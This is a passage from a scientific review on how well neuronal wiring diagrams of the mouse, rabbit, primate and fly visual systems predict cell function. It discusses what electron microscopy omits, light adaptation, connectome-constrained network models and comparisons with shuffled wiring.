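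Recordings like these could also test part of the prediction about gc31-56. If researchers identified the same type in e2198, its responses to the moving bars could show whether it is direction-selective, but not whether it is sensitive to motion in general, because that requires a comparison with a stationary stimulus.

In Eyewire II, Ströh and colleagues matched anatomy to calcium responses in 224 ganglion cells and 153 displaced amacrine cells, whose bodies lie among the ganglion cells. They used a wider range of stimuli, which included moving bars, light that flickered at changing frequencies and contrasts, and 113 five-second clips of outdoor scenes in the colours that mice can see. They repeated five of the clips to measure how reliably each cell responded.

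Many anatomical types gave consistent responses, including the sustained ON alpha cell, a well-known type of ganglion cell. Responses to the moving bar were less consistent in others, such as UHD cells, which are small ganglion cells strongly suppressed by light in their surround. The position of the stimulus may explain some of this variation, because the researchers centred it on the recorded patch of retina instead of on each cell.

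ON starburst cells changed even more. The researchers recorded five small patches one after another, and the cells' responses to flicker became increasingly suppressed from the second patch to the fourth, then recovered in the fifth, which followed a longer pause. The likely cause is light adaptation, since the stimuli for one patch also lit its neighbours. Predicting a cell's response may therefore require knowing both its type and how much light it has recently received.

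The 224 recorded ganglion cells are only about 5% of those reconstructed in Eyewire II. Ströh and colleagues suggest linking the map to a separate dataset of responses from about 80,000 cells in the ganglion cell layer. This could provide expected responses for thousands of unrecorded cells, but by matching them to types that others had already recorded rather than by working out responses from the cells' inputs.

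### Two predictions about human colour vision

Recognising a cell type can mislead when its connections differ between species. Kim, Packer and colleagues mapped the human fovea and found two kinds of connection, both involving S cones, that are rare or absent in macaques. S cones are most sensitive to short wavelengths, and the other cones, M and L, to medium and long ones.

The first kind links cones to each other through gap junctions. In other primates, S cones make few or no such contacts with L and M cones, which may help keep the colour signals separate. In the human fovea, the 16 S cones averaged 5.25 contacts each with L and M cones, not far below the average of 6.89 among L and M cones. Kim, Packer and colleagues predict that these contacts could alter which wavelengths the S cones' output represents. If current flows through the contacts, an S cone should respond slightly to light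 that mainly stimulates its L and M neighbours, but the images do not show how strong this effect would be. Earlier anatomical studies also reported such contacts in human retinas, so the evidence comes from more than one donor.

The second kind links S cones to H1 cells, one of the two types of horizontal cell in the human retina. In macaques and marmosets, H1 cells make few or no connections with S cones. In the human map, H1 cells received an average of 43% of the connections that ten S cones made with horizontal cells, and H2 cells received the other 57%. Kim, Packer and colleagues therefore predict that human H1 cells respond to all three kinds of cone, with only a small contribution from S cones.

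The cell counts allow a rough estimate of that contribution. The block contains 16 S cones and 297 L and M cones, and H1 cells receive about 98% of the horizontal-cell connections from L and M cones. If every cone makes the same number of connections:

S-cone share of H1 input = (16 × 0.43) ÷ (16 × 0.43 + 297 × 0.98) ≈ 2.3%

Such a small signal could be hard to detect. It may still matter, because H1 cells help form the surround of midget ganglion cells, which researchers associate with red-green colour vision. Experiments on human perception suggest that the red-green channel also receives a small S-cone signal, which could enter through H1 cells.

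Kim, Packer and colleagues left both predictions for others to test. To do so, physiologists would need living human retina and light that stimulates S cones separately from the other cones. The predictions are a better test of wiring than most of the 2013 proposals because they come from the connections themselves. Someone who recognised an H1 cell and relied on findings from macaques would have predicted almost no S-cone input.

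### Recording first in the macaque

In *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, Kim, Peterson and colleagues instead recorded from cells before reconstructing them. Physiologists had long failed to find direction-selective ganglion cells in primates. The researchers injected a tracer into brain areas that receive the retina's output, and the ganglion cells carried it back to the retina. Bright light then made the tracer spread through their dendrites. Under a light microscope, the researchers could distinguish 19 types, which made up about 97% of the ganglion cells outside the central retina.

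One rare type, about 1.5% of the total, had two layers of looping dendrites at the same depths as the starburst dendrites. It looked like the direction-selective ganglion cells of mice and rabbits, so the researchers suspected that it had the same function. They recorded from 26 of these cells and found an average selectivity of 0.82 on an index where 0 means no directional preference. The anatomical prediction clearly succeeded, but it required only a comparison of cell shapes across species, not a wiring diagram.

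The next discovery did depend on a connection, though the evidence for it came from a second tracer rather than electron micrographs. The tracer passed from these ganglion cells through gap junctions into A1 cells, which are amacrine cells with several axons that extend for millimetres. Because of this link, the researchers expected A1 cells to be direction-selective too, and tests confirmed it. The average index was 0.7 for voltage in five cells and 0.47 for the number of impulses in 12.

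The researchers first identified an A1 cell by recording from it, then burned marks around it with a laser so that they could find it again in electron microscope images. In the parts they reconstructed, the cell's dendrites only received synapses and its axons only made them, mostly onto the terminals of bipolar cells. The reconstruction showed where the cell's signals go, which the recordings had not.

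The researchers had also recorded from the starburst cell whose bipolar inputs they reconstructed. Their drug experiments on other starburst cells had shown that blocking GABA receptors preserved the preference for expanding rings, while weakening the surround that bipolar cells inherit from the outer retina eliminated it. The reconstruction showed inhibitory synapses on the starburst dendrites, and without the drug experiments the researchers could easily have attributed the preference to them.

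## What the images leave out and how responses change with fixed wiring

A wiring diagram may give only an estimate of the number of synapses between two cells. It usually omits the sign and strength of those synapses, the timing of their signals, gap junctions, ion channels in the membrane, neuromodulators and the effects of recent light. Some of these omissions barely affect a conclusion about the retina, but others reverse it.

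### Contacts that may not be synapses

Contact is a better guide to synapses in the outer retina than in the inner retina. *Connectivity map of bipolar cells and photoreceptors in the mouse retina* (Behrens, Schubert and colleagues, 2016) reused the e2006 dataset to trace the connections between photoreceptors and bipolar cells, although its stain hides synapses. A cone's ribbon synapses all lie on the underside of its swollen terminal, the pedicle. ON bipolar dendrites push a few hundred nanometres into the underside, while OFF dendrites lie flat against it. A dendrite that touches the side of the pedicle is probably passing by without forming a synapse there.

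They found 20,944 contacts in 2,620 pairs of cones and bipolar cells. They labelled 225 pairs by hand as connected or unconnected, then trained software to make the same decision from seven measurements, such as the area of the contact and its distance from the centre of the pedicle. The software agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time.

The map contradicted some established rules. Researchers had thought that rod bipolar cells received input only from rods, but three-quarters of them also connected to at least one cone. The XBC connected to only about a fifth of the cones within reach of its dendrites.

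In the published reviews, two of the paper's three reviewers questioned the human labels because nobody could check them against visible synapses. Behrens and colleagues replied that these synapses are so regular in shape that a trained observer can hardly mistake them, and that the software's errors were spread evenly across the bipolar types. This is a good answer for common connections but less reassuring for rare ones, because a few false detections could make up a large share of them. For one unexpected connection, from rods to OFF bipolar cells, they could also cite earlier work that had found glutamate receptors at the contacts.

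The remaining reviewer expected few systematic errors in the outer retina but wrote that in the inner plexiform layer proximity can "rarely be used, if ever". For example, in the rabbit volume RC1, Anderson and colleagues followed one ganglion cell dendrite past an ON cone bipolar cell that lay against it for more than 2 micrometres. The bipolar cell made a ribbon synapse onto a tiny amacrine dendrite nearby but none onto the ganglion cell. Cells that do connect may also touch elsewhere without a synapse. Rod bipolar cells always connect to the lower dendrites of the AII amacrine cell, but *The AII amacrine cell connectome* (Marc, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports no synapse at six places where rod bipolar axons touched its upper branches.

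The reviewer's verdict is still too strong for some inner connections. The order in which bipolar types contact ON starburst dendrites was first inferred from contact area, and Ding and colleagues found the same order in a map where the synapses were visible. The verdict is more convincing for contacts between amacrine cells, because nobody has worked out how to tell which of those contacts in e2006 are synapses.

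A synapse with the right structure may also have little effect. The same reviewer suspected that the contacts between cones and rod bipolar cells matter for development, not for vision. Behrens and colleagues accepted that the contacts could be left over from development but thought this less likely, since they look like ordinary cone synapses and earlier recordings had suggested that some rod bipolar cells receive cone signals. Conversely, transmitter can act where there is no synapse, as acetylcholine from starburst cells does. The review *Retinal Neurochemistry* reports that considerable glutamate spills over from bipolar cell terminals and may activate receptors on neighbouring cells.

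### Sign, strength and ion channels

The shape of a synapse is an unreliable guide to its sign. Of 19 contacts that Behrens and colleagues examined on seven XBCs, 16 resembled the flat kind that OFF cells normally make. But the depth of the XBC's axon, recordings from the cell and its production of the receptor mGluR6 all indicate that it is an ON cell. Predicting its response to light from the shape of its synapses would probably give the wrong sign.

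A similar problem arose with TH1 cells, the main source of dopamine in the mammalian retina. Electron micrographs showed that they make a few very large synapses on AII cells, but not whether those synapses excite or inhibit. Researchers had thought that TH1 cells also released GABA, which would make the synapses inhibitory. Anderson and colleagues tested nine TH1 cells from a rabbit with antibodies and found as much glutamate as in ganglion cells, but no measurable GABA. The synapses are therefore probably excitatory, although a cell's contents don't prove what it releases. Marc and colleagues think these synapses may dominate the AII cell's response to brightening in daylight.

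Anatomy gives more information about strength. The five AII cells that Marc and colleagues reconstructed each contacted nine to 17 rod bipolar cells, with a standard deviation equal to 28% of the mean. The number of ribbon synapses they received from those cells varied much less, averaging 75.6 with a standard deviation of 3, or 4% of the mean. Marc and colleagues infer that an AII cell regulates its number of synapses rather than its number of partners. Modelling of the crab's stomach circuit had suggested that circuits could compensate for variable connections by adjusting their strengths, and Marc and colleagues regard the precision in AII cells as the opposite.

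The inference about synapse number is reasonable, though it rests on five cells from one rabbit. In the mouse, the two counts vary by similar amounts, which Marc and colleagues attribute to the smaller size of the cells. But a tightly controlled number of synapses does not imply that each one has a fixed strength. AII cells receive about eight times as much synaptic area from ON amacrine cells as from rod bipolar cells, yet they are best known for the signal they get from rod bipolar cells. Many of the amacrine cells receive input from cones, so they probably contribute much less in the dimmest light. The area of a synapse does not show how often it is active or how its receptors behave. *Functional properties of GABAA receptors of AII amacrine cells* cites the 28 types of partner in Marc and colleagues' map, but uses functional experiments to study the receptors.

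Micrographs do not show timing either, which is why Srivastava and colleagues had to image glutamate release to test the space-time hypothesis.

Ion channels strongly affect how starburst dendrites respond. Oesch and Taylor found that part of the directional response in rabbit starburst cells comes from sodium channels that resist tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks most sodium channels, so even a standard drug test could miss them.

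### Gap junctions in the night-vision pathway

When gap junctions are invisible, a map also misses the main route by which AII cells pass rod signals into the ON pathway. In dim light, rods pass their signals to rod bipolar cells, which excite AII cells and do not contact ganglion cells directly. AII cells then send current through gap junctions into ON cone bipolar cells. They also inhibit OFF cone bipolar cells (and some OFF ganglion cells) with glycine, and a map of chemical synapses alone would show this route into the OFF pathway.

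RC1 includes both routes. At its resolution of about 2 nanometres, a gap junction appears as a dark band where two membranes seem to fuse. Anderson and colleagues re-imaged some candidates at 0.3 nanometres, tilting the section to get a clear view across the membranes, and confirmed every one they checked. By 2014, annotators had marked more than 3,800 gap junctions in the volume. Marc and colleagues found that AII cells were coupled to every ON cone bipolar cell they encountered in the ON half of the inner plexiform layer, but never to a rod bipolar cell. They counted at least 28 classes of partner for the AII cell, more than anyone had reported for any other vertebrate neuron.

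Eyewire II covers about 20 times the area of RC1, but gap junctions are not visible at its resolution of 8 nanometres per pixel. To find some of them, Ströh and colleagues suggest starting with places where two cell types known to be coupled, such as AII cells and cone bipolar cells, touch without any sign of a chemical synapse. Software could use these places as examples when searching the rest of the volume. This could recover much of the night-vision pathway, where researchers already know what to expect. The results would be harder to trust for unexpected gap junctions, such as those Nath and Schwartz found to underlie a ganglion cell's orientation selectivity.

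### How dopamine can redirect a signal

Even when gap junctions are visible, researchers cannot see whether the channels are open. Marc and colleagues measured 525 gap junctions between AII cells and 172 between AII cells and ON cone bipolar cells. The two kinds had similar average diameters, 267 and 238 nanometres, but a typical AII cell had 6 to 7 square micrometres of junction with other AII cells and about 1 with bipolar cells. If every square micrometre conducted equally well, an AII cell's coupling to other AII cells would be about seven times stronger than its coupling to bipolar cells.

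Earlier recordings had indicated that dopamine, light adaptation or both weaken the coupling between AII cells, with less effect on their coupling to bipolar cells. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a signal starts in one AII cell while its neighbours are at rest, and its current divides among the gap junctions in proportion to their conductance:

share reaching bipolar cells = *G*ᴮ ÷ (*G*ᴮ + *G*ᴬ)

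*G*ᴮ is the total conductance to bipolar cells and *G*ᴬ the total conductance to other AII cells. With values of 1 and 6.5, taken from the areas, 13% of the current reaches the bipolar cells and the rest spreads sideways to other AII cells. If dopamine reduced *G*ᴬ to a tenth of its value, an invented figure, the bipolar cells' share would rise to 61%. Most of the current would then flow forwards into the ON pathway, even though every gap junction was still in place.

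In RC1, the area of a gap junction is a poor guide to its state. The rabbit was adapted to light, which should weaken coupling between AII cells, yet the junctions between these cells had by far the larger total area. Marc and colleagues caution that the regulation of coupling may be more complicated than the early studies suggested, and write that "no complete model emerges from these anatomical data".

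The state of the gap junctions also affects what the newly found cone inputs to rod bipolar cells might do. If cones activate rod bipolar cells in daylight, the AII cells should inhibit the OFF pathway. Behrens and colleagues point out that the same signal would also strengthen the ON pathway if the gap junctions between AII and ON bipolar cells were open. They add that it is unclear whether these junctions are open in a light-adapted retina.

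A wiring diagram can identify the likely source of the dopamine. TH1 cells make synapses on the thick neck of the AII cell, but the gap junctions are on dendrites farther down. The diagram doesn't show how much dopamine reaches those dendrites or when.

### A preferred direction that reverses

The best retinal evidence for the constraint view comes from cells that change their preference without changes in their wiring. In 2012, Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues reported that visual stimulation could reverse the preferred direction of some direction-selective ganglion cells. In 2014, Vlasits and colleagues reported that stimulation could also change the polarity of the excitatory input to starburst cells. According to Ichinose and Habib, certain stimuli switched ON starburst cells from depolarising to hyperpolarising in response to light, which altered the ganglion cells' tuning because direction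 selectivity depends on starburst cells.

The earlier formula for starburst inhibition shows how a ganglion cell's preferred direction could reverse without new synapses. In the example, the cell had nine synapses from right-pointing dendrites and one from left-pointing dendrites. It preferred leftward motion because it received 2.8 units of inhibition during leftward motion and 9.2 during rightward motion. Each synapse supplied *a* units of inhibition during outward motion and *b* during inward motion. If stimulation swapped *a* and *b*, the two totals would also swap, and the cell would prefer rightward motion.

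The real change may be more complex than a simple swap. Direction selectivity also depends on the order in which excitation and inhibition arrive, and a starburst cell that light suppresses would release GABA at a different time from one that light excites.

Electron microscopy requires fixed tissue, so nobody could have compared synapses in the same tissue before and after the reversal. But the asymmetric inhibition takes about two days to appear during development, so the circuit is very unlikely to have rebuilt itself in reverse during a recording. So the antiparallel rule predicts a ganglion cell's usual preferred direction from its starburst inputs, but not its preference after every kind of stimulation.

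The balance between ON and OFF responses can change too. Ichinose and Habib cite two studies in which some ganglion cells that respond to both brightening and dimming switched between ON-dominated and OFF-dominated responses as the background light rose from night-time to daytime levels. In other studies, bright light across the whole field changed the polarity of some ganglion cells, an effect the researchers attributed to amacrine cells with wide branches.

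The fastest example comes from the salamander. Geffen, de Vries and Meister (2007), in *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On*, shifted the part of the image far from a ganglion cell's receptive field, as a rapid eye movement would. For about 100 milliseconds, many cells that normally respond to dimming responded to brightening instead. These cells receive input from both ON and OFF bipolar cells, and the OFF input normally dominates. The distant shift changed the strengths of the two inputs in opposite directions. Counting the synapses from each kind of bipolar cell would at best have shown which input usually dominates.

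### Light adaptation in Eyewire II

Eyewire II contains a less dramatic case, but with both recordings and anatomy. Ströh and colleagues found that the ON starburst cells, whose responses to flicker changed from patch to patch, also responded later and later to the moving bar from the second patch to the fourth. The delay disappeared in the fifth patch, which was recorded after a longer pause.

To test whether accumulated light could be responsible, they estimated each patch's exposure with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with light and drains away over time:

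τ d*a*/d*t* = −*a* + *I*

Here *a* is the accumulated effect of the light, *I* is the intensity of the stimulus and τ is 240 seconds. After the stimulus stops, 78% of the effect remains at one minute, 37% at four minutes and 5% at 12, so a few extra minutes between recordings can make a large difference. The estimated effect at the start of recording was lower in the fifth patch than in the three before it, which matches the recovery in the cells' responses.

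This makes light adaptation a plausible cause but does not prove it. The calculation estimates exposure and does not predict the responses. It leaves out light from the microscope's laser, which Ströh and colleagues assumed was roughly the same for every patch. The fifth patch also lay slightly closer to the edge of the area the stimuli had covered, and all the recordings came from one mouse.

The changes support the constraint view less strongly than the reversals do, because they affected the size and timing of responses, and Ströh and colleagues did not report a change in preferred direction. They still complicate using the dataset to link wiring to function. Two ON starburst cells with similar connections may have different recorded responses because one patch was recorded second and the other fourth. Ströh and colleagues call this a confound that future analyses will need to account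 for.

### What finer images and gene expression can supply

Supporters of the missing-link view can reply that many of these omissions come from particular datasets, not from wiring diagrams in general. Gap junctions are the clearest example, since a suitable method can reveal them in the mouse. *Classification of Mouse Retinal Bipolar Cells* (Tsukamoto and Omi, 2017) used transmission electron microscopy to identify both chemical synapses and gap junctions at the axon terminals of all 15 mouse bipolar types.

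The obstacle is the time and storage needed to image a large area at high resolution. RC1 required more than 350,000 images, five months of imaging and 16.5 terabytes of storage. At the same resolution and speed, imaging the area of Eyewire II with the same number of sections would take about eight years and 330 terabytes. Faster microscopes would shorten the imaging time, but the trade-off between area and resolution explains why the largest retinal map lacks a kind of connection that a much smaller map included in 2011.

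Chemical labels can fill some gaps without finer images. Glycine leaks from AII cells into the bipolar cells coupled to them by gap junctions, so Anderson and colleagues measured it with antibodies. On their brightness scale, the signal averaged 63 in ON bipolar cells with gap junctions (32 cells), 15 in OFF bipolar cells (42 cells) and 5 in rod bipolar cells (12 cells). They estimated a less than 2% chance of confusing a coupled ON cell with an OFF cell using the glycine signal alone.

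Gene expression can also supply some of the information missing from the images. *Cell ontology in an age of data-driven cell classification* describes how researchers sorted mouse bipolar cells into 15 types by the genes active in 25,000 individual cells, then used marker genes to find out what each type looks like under a microscope. Matching a cell in a wiring diagram to one of these types lets researchers infer which receptors and channels it probably makes. Ströh and colleagues propose a similar link for ganglion cells, using measurements of electrical responses, shape and gene activity from the same cells in other retinas.

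These methods help with some quantities much more than others.

| Missing quantity | What could supply it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a synapse | A stain that shows ribbons and vesicles | Whether the synapse is active, and how far its transmitter spreads |
| Sign and receptor | Antibodies, or gene activity in the same cell type | The effect of cells that release two transmitters |
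| Strength | The number and size of synapses, as a rough guide | How readily each synapse releases transmitter |
| Timing | Recordings from the same cell type | Whether the timing is the same at every target |
| Gap junctions | Images at about 2 nanometres | How many channels are open |
| Ion channels | Gene activity in the same cell type | Where the channels lie and how many are active |
| Neuromodulators | The cells that release them and the cells with receptors | How much is present at a given moment |
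| Recent light | A record of the lighting during the experiment | How strongly each cell type adapts |

Sign is the easiest to recover, since it often follows from cell type. Ion channels are harder to recover. A list of active genes might show that a starburst cell can make a certain channel, but Hausselt and colleagues' model also depended on a difference in resting voltage between the inner and outer dendrite. The values in the last two rows can change within one experiment while cell type and wiring stay the same.

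A fuller map could also reveal the pathway behind a switch in response. In the salamander, it would show that the ganglion cell receives both ON and OFF input, and perhaps which amacrine cells carry the signal from the distant image to those inputs. The switch would then be an ordinary effect of activity elsewhere in the circuit. Similarly, the response of the mouse's VGluT3 amacrine cell reverses when a stimulus extends into the cell's surround. Kim and colleagues traced this reversal to inhibition of both the cell and its inputs. A complete diagram should contain these inhibitory connections.

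This is a good argument against the claim that a rapid switch has nothing to do with wiring, but it is less helpful for predicting the switch. Most bipolar and ganglion cells receive input from many amacrine cells, and a map that shows a route from the periphery does not show whether the signal along that route is strong enough to reverse a response or only weakens it slightly.

Wiring maps are even less able to explain changes that outlast the stimulus. A complete map of the connections between rods, cones, bipolar cells and starburst cells might suggest several routes by which light could reverse a starburst cell's response, but the same map would describe the retina before and after the reversal. To tell which direction a ganglion cell preferred at a particular moment, researchers would also need to know which stimuli the retina had recently received and how they had changed its synapses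 and cells.

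## Models that combine a wiring diagram with a task or recordings

A wiring diagram omits the strength and timing of its connections, but a computer can search for values that make the mapped network perform a task or respond as real neurons do. The combination view depends on whether this search finds values close to the real ones. The best tests so far come from the fruit fly. Its optic lobes are the equivalent of the mammalian retina, and their map is much more complete.

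To build a connectome-constrained model, researchers first let one simulated neuron influence another only if the wiring diagram shows a synapse between the real ones. They then assume that all neurons of the same type share the same unknown values, such as how quickly the cell responds, which leaves far fewer values to find. Next, a training program adjusts these values until the network performs a task or reproduces a set of recordings. Finally, the researchers compare the simulated responses with measurements not used in training.

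An early example, *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (2018), describes a fly network that was trained to track objects in natural videos and reproduced known preferences for orientation and direction in part of the optic lobe. The paper also gives a reason to expect such models to work. Inferring wiring from function is hard because many different circuits can perform the same task, but a circuit with few connections may be capable of only a few functions.

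### A fly visual system with 734 unknown values

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. They described the voltage *V* of each neuron *i* with a simplified version of the usual equation:

τ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + *V*₀ + Σⱼ α σ *N*ᵢⱼ *f*(*V*ⱼ) + *e*ᵢ

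The map gives *N*, the number of synapses from neuron *j*. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and comes mostly from the genes that each cell type expresses. The function *f* converts the sending cell's voltage into transmitter release, and *e* is the light falling on a photoreceptor. Training can change only the cell's response time τ, its resting voltage *V*₀ and the strength of a single synapse, α. All neurons of a type share the same τ and *V*₀, and all connections from one type to another share the same α.

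These assumptions reduce the number of unknown values enormously.

| Assumption added | Unknown values left |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| The same circuit repeats across the visual field | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no more than five columns away | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types connected in the map can connect | 55,185 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

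Assuming that the circuit repeats gives the largest cut in absolute terms. The fly's eye is a regular lattice, and most of the modelled cell types appear once in each column beneath it. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore combined several partial reconstructions into one standard circuit and repeated it across 721 columns.

They trained the network on clips from an animated film, *Sintel*, for which the true motion of every part of the image is available. A second, smaller network estimated that motion from the simulated neurons' activity at a single moment. Detecting motion requires comparing different moments, so the fly network had to make that comparison. They trained 50 versions, which reached similar performance with different parameter values.

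The researchers then compared the simulated responses with 26 published studies. Physiologists had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to brightening or to dimming, and the median prediction across the models was correct for all 32. The model that performed the task best was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells are selective for the direction of moving bright edges and T5 cells for the direction of moving dark edges, while the cells that provide their input had no preferred direction.

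Networks with the real wiring and random values also predicted the preferences for brightening and dimming accurately, so the map and the signs of the connections were nearly enough to predict them. The trained networks' success on these preferences is therefore not good evidence that training on a task helps. The random networks failed on direction selectivity, which was a harder test. Networks trained with only a list of which cell types connect, instead of the detailed map, also did poorly. When the researchers supplied the connections between individual cells but not the synapse counts, training could still produce direction selectivity, but the preferred direction was not reliably correct.

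The mechanism in the best models resembles Barlow and Levick's veto in the rabbit. T4 cells respond less to motion in the null direction mainly because of the timing of inhibition from Mi4 cells. As in recordings, the simulated voltages showed suppression in the null direction and no boost in the preferred direction. Tm4, one of the main inputs to T5, responded incorrectly to brightening in the model. The model also omits electrical synapses and neuromodulators, but it still reproduced the main features of motion detection.

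The modellers did not train on the recordings, but they could have known what a successful result would look like because all 26 studies appeared before the model. Predictions for cells with unknown responses are a stricter test. For example, the models suggest that TmY3 cells respond selectively to the direction of bright edges and may form a motion pathway parallel to T4 and T5.

### Good solutions that disagree

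Training did not always produce the same circuit. T4c cells, one of the four T4 subtypes, prefer upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which these cells preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) calculates that a network that always reports no motion has an error of 5.77. The difference between the upward and downward groups is therefore only about 4% of the improvement from training.

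Models with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity (a correlation of 0.60), so task performance is a useful guide, but it is too weak to rely on for an individual cell. Liu cites *FlyHack* (2026) as showing that conclusions about mechanism in these models depend on both which trained version is used and how an experimenter intervenes in it.

A recording can rule out wrong models that the task does not. In the models with the correct T4c preference, Mi4 responds to brightening and another input, Mi9, to dimming, as they do in the fly. In the models with the reversed T4c preference, the responses of Mi4 and Mi9 are also reversed. Someone who had measured only T4c could therefore discard the wrong models and correctly infer the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

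A chain of three neurons shows why this works. Suppose a photoreceptor makes four synapses on a middle cell, which makes five on an output cell. If one synapse has strength *a* in the first connection and *b* in the second, and the signals simply multiply, a unit of light produces:

middle cell = 4*a*

output cell = 5*b* × 4*a* = 20*ab*

If the task requires an output of 10, then *ab* must be 0.5. The middle cell's response could be 4 (with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5) or 2 (with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1), since both produce the same output. Recording the middle cell gives *a*, and therefore *b*. Recording the output cell would add nothing, because the task already fixes its response.

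More generally, let θ and θ′ be any two sets of unknown values that are compatible with the wiring. Recordings of some neurons determine the responses of the rest if:

recorded(θ) = recorded(θ′) implies unrecorded(θ) = unrecorded(θ′)

The individual values may still differ, as long as the responses agree. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this problem in networks whose connections form loops. Liu cites it as concluding that wiring alone does not determine a network's activity. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) had already made a similar point about models of spiking neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work in which recordings from a small subset of neurons removed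 the ambiguity. The toy chain suggests that it also matters which neurons are recorded, not just how many.

The density of the wiring also affects how well a model can predict neurons' responses. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections, but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. The median correlation between the responses of original and copied neurons was 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80%. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the median above 0.9 at every density. For the retina, this makes a map with visible synapses much more valuable than one based on contact area, provided that synapse counts are a fair guide to strength.

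Some models use recordings in place of a task. *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses* (2025) combines the fly connectome with recorded responses and reports accurate predictions of ON and OFF responses and direction selectivity. Because the model uses recordings, the informative predictions are those for neurons whose own recordings were left out.

### Receptive fields from synapse counts

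In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Sebastian Seung (2024) tried to predict function without training a network. He chose three types of fly cell called Dm3, whose responses to light nobody had reported. Their strongest input comes from Tm1, a cell type with one cell for each point in the fly's hexagonal image. Earlier recordings had shown that each Tm1 cell responds to roughly one such point.

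The method was to locate the Tm1 cells that connect to each Dm3 cell and count their synapses. If the Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs, the counts form a map of its receptive field:

predicted response = Σ (synapses from the Tm1 cell at each point × that cell's response)

Suppose a Dm3 cell receives eight synapses from each of three Tm1 cells in a row. A dark line along the row activates all three cells, and so 24 synapses, while a line across the row activates one cell and its 8 synapses. The real maps of these inputs were elongated, typically about four times as long as wide, and the three Dm3 types lay along the three main axes of the lattice. Seung therefore predicted that each type prefers dark stimuli at a different orientation. He made similar predictions for three types of TmY cell.

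The cells' shapes already hinted at this, because the dendrites of the three Dm3 types point in three different directions. If a map gets credit only for what a light microscope could not show, the more valuable predictions concern stimuli outside the main receptive field. Each Dm3 type connects mostly to the other two types rather than to its own. Since these cells are probably inhibitory, stimuli beside the receptive field should suppress the response. Another pathway, through excitatory T2a cells, should strengthen the response to stimuli beyond the ends of the field. Seung estimated the strength of each two-step pathway by multiplying the share of synapses at each step. This assumes that synapse counts are a good guide to physiological strength. He acknowledged that inferring these effects from two-step pathways was a conceptual leap.

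These predictions come closer to a fair test of wiring than most of the 2013 proposals about the mouse retina. They specify the orientation, the preference for dark stimuli and where other stimuli should strengthen or weaken the response. But they still use physiology, because researchers could not translate the synapse map into a visual response without the Tm1 recordings.

### Does the real wiring beat a shuffled one?

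Training may make a model succeed whatever wiring it starts with, so researchers need to compare the model with one whose wiring has been shuffled. Two papers from late 2026 show how much the result of this comparison depends on how the wiring is shuffled and on the values researchers give the shuffled network.

Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, used a map of the whole fly brain, with 139,255 neurons. They fed images into a model of the eye, passed the activity through three rounds of connections, and read the answer from Kenyon cells, which belong to a brain region involved in learning. The network had to distinguish colours, tell circles from stars, and decide which of two colours had more dots.

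The researchers compared the real wiring with four shuffled networks. They calculated wiring cost by multiplying the distance between each connected pair of cell bodies by the number of synapses between them, then adding up the results.

| Shuffled network | What it preserves | Accuracy on shapes and dots, compared with the real wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Each neuron's number of outgoing connections | Higher |
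| Connection-pruned | Total wiring cost, but connections are longer on average | Higher |
| Synapse-bin | Total wiring cost and the distribution of connection lengths | Slightly lower |
| Neuron-bin | Which neurons connect, with synapse counts shuffled among connections of similar length | Slightly lower |

All the networks distinguished colours almost perfectly. On shapes, where guessing would give 50%, the network with the real wiring scored 64% and the least constrained networks about 70%. When the two colours of dots covered equal total areas, the network with the real wiring was right 64% of the time if one colour had 1.5 times as many dots as the other, and 85% if it had five times as many.

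Correig-Fraga and colleagues claim in their abstract that the real wiring is consistently more accurate "at matched wiring cost", but the connection-pruned network has the same total wiring cost and is more accurate than the real wiring. The claim holds only for the two networks that also match the real distribution of connection lengths. The researchers argue, reasonably, that these two are more biologically plausible, but they made only one network of each kind. Another shuffle by the same method might have scored differently, and the reported differences are small.

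"Structure alone" is also too strong, because the researchers trained a separate strength for every connection, whereas the 2024 model shared strengths between cells of the same type. In the main analysis, training could even turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. The strongest evidence that structure matters is that the real wiring reached 92% on the colour task before training. The other results show that the fly's wiring can support these tasks with suitable connection strengths, which may differ from those in real flies.

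Liu examined a different weakness. In some models, researchers adjust the unmeasured values until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the shuffled network. This favours the real wiring, even though the two networks differ only in their wiring. Suppose an unmeasured value has two possible settings. The real wiring scores 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second, and the shuffled wiring scores 0.5 and 0.9, so their averages are equal. A modeller who keeps only settings where the real wiring scores at least 0.8 will keep just the first, and will find that the real wiring scores 0.4 higher.

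To measure the bias, Liu labelled one shuffled network "real" and compared it with others shuffled in the same way. The falsely labelled network scored higher on average in all six sets of comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.184. When comparing the real wiring with shuffled versions, Liu therefore also tuned each wiring separately. Where independent measurements existed, a third comparison allowed only values that agreed with them. The table gives the real wiring's advantage in two fly circuits, measured by accuracy after learning in the first and memory for a direction in the second.

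| Circuit and shuffled feature | Values tuned on the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned separately within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: reward and punishment signals mixed | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
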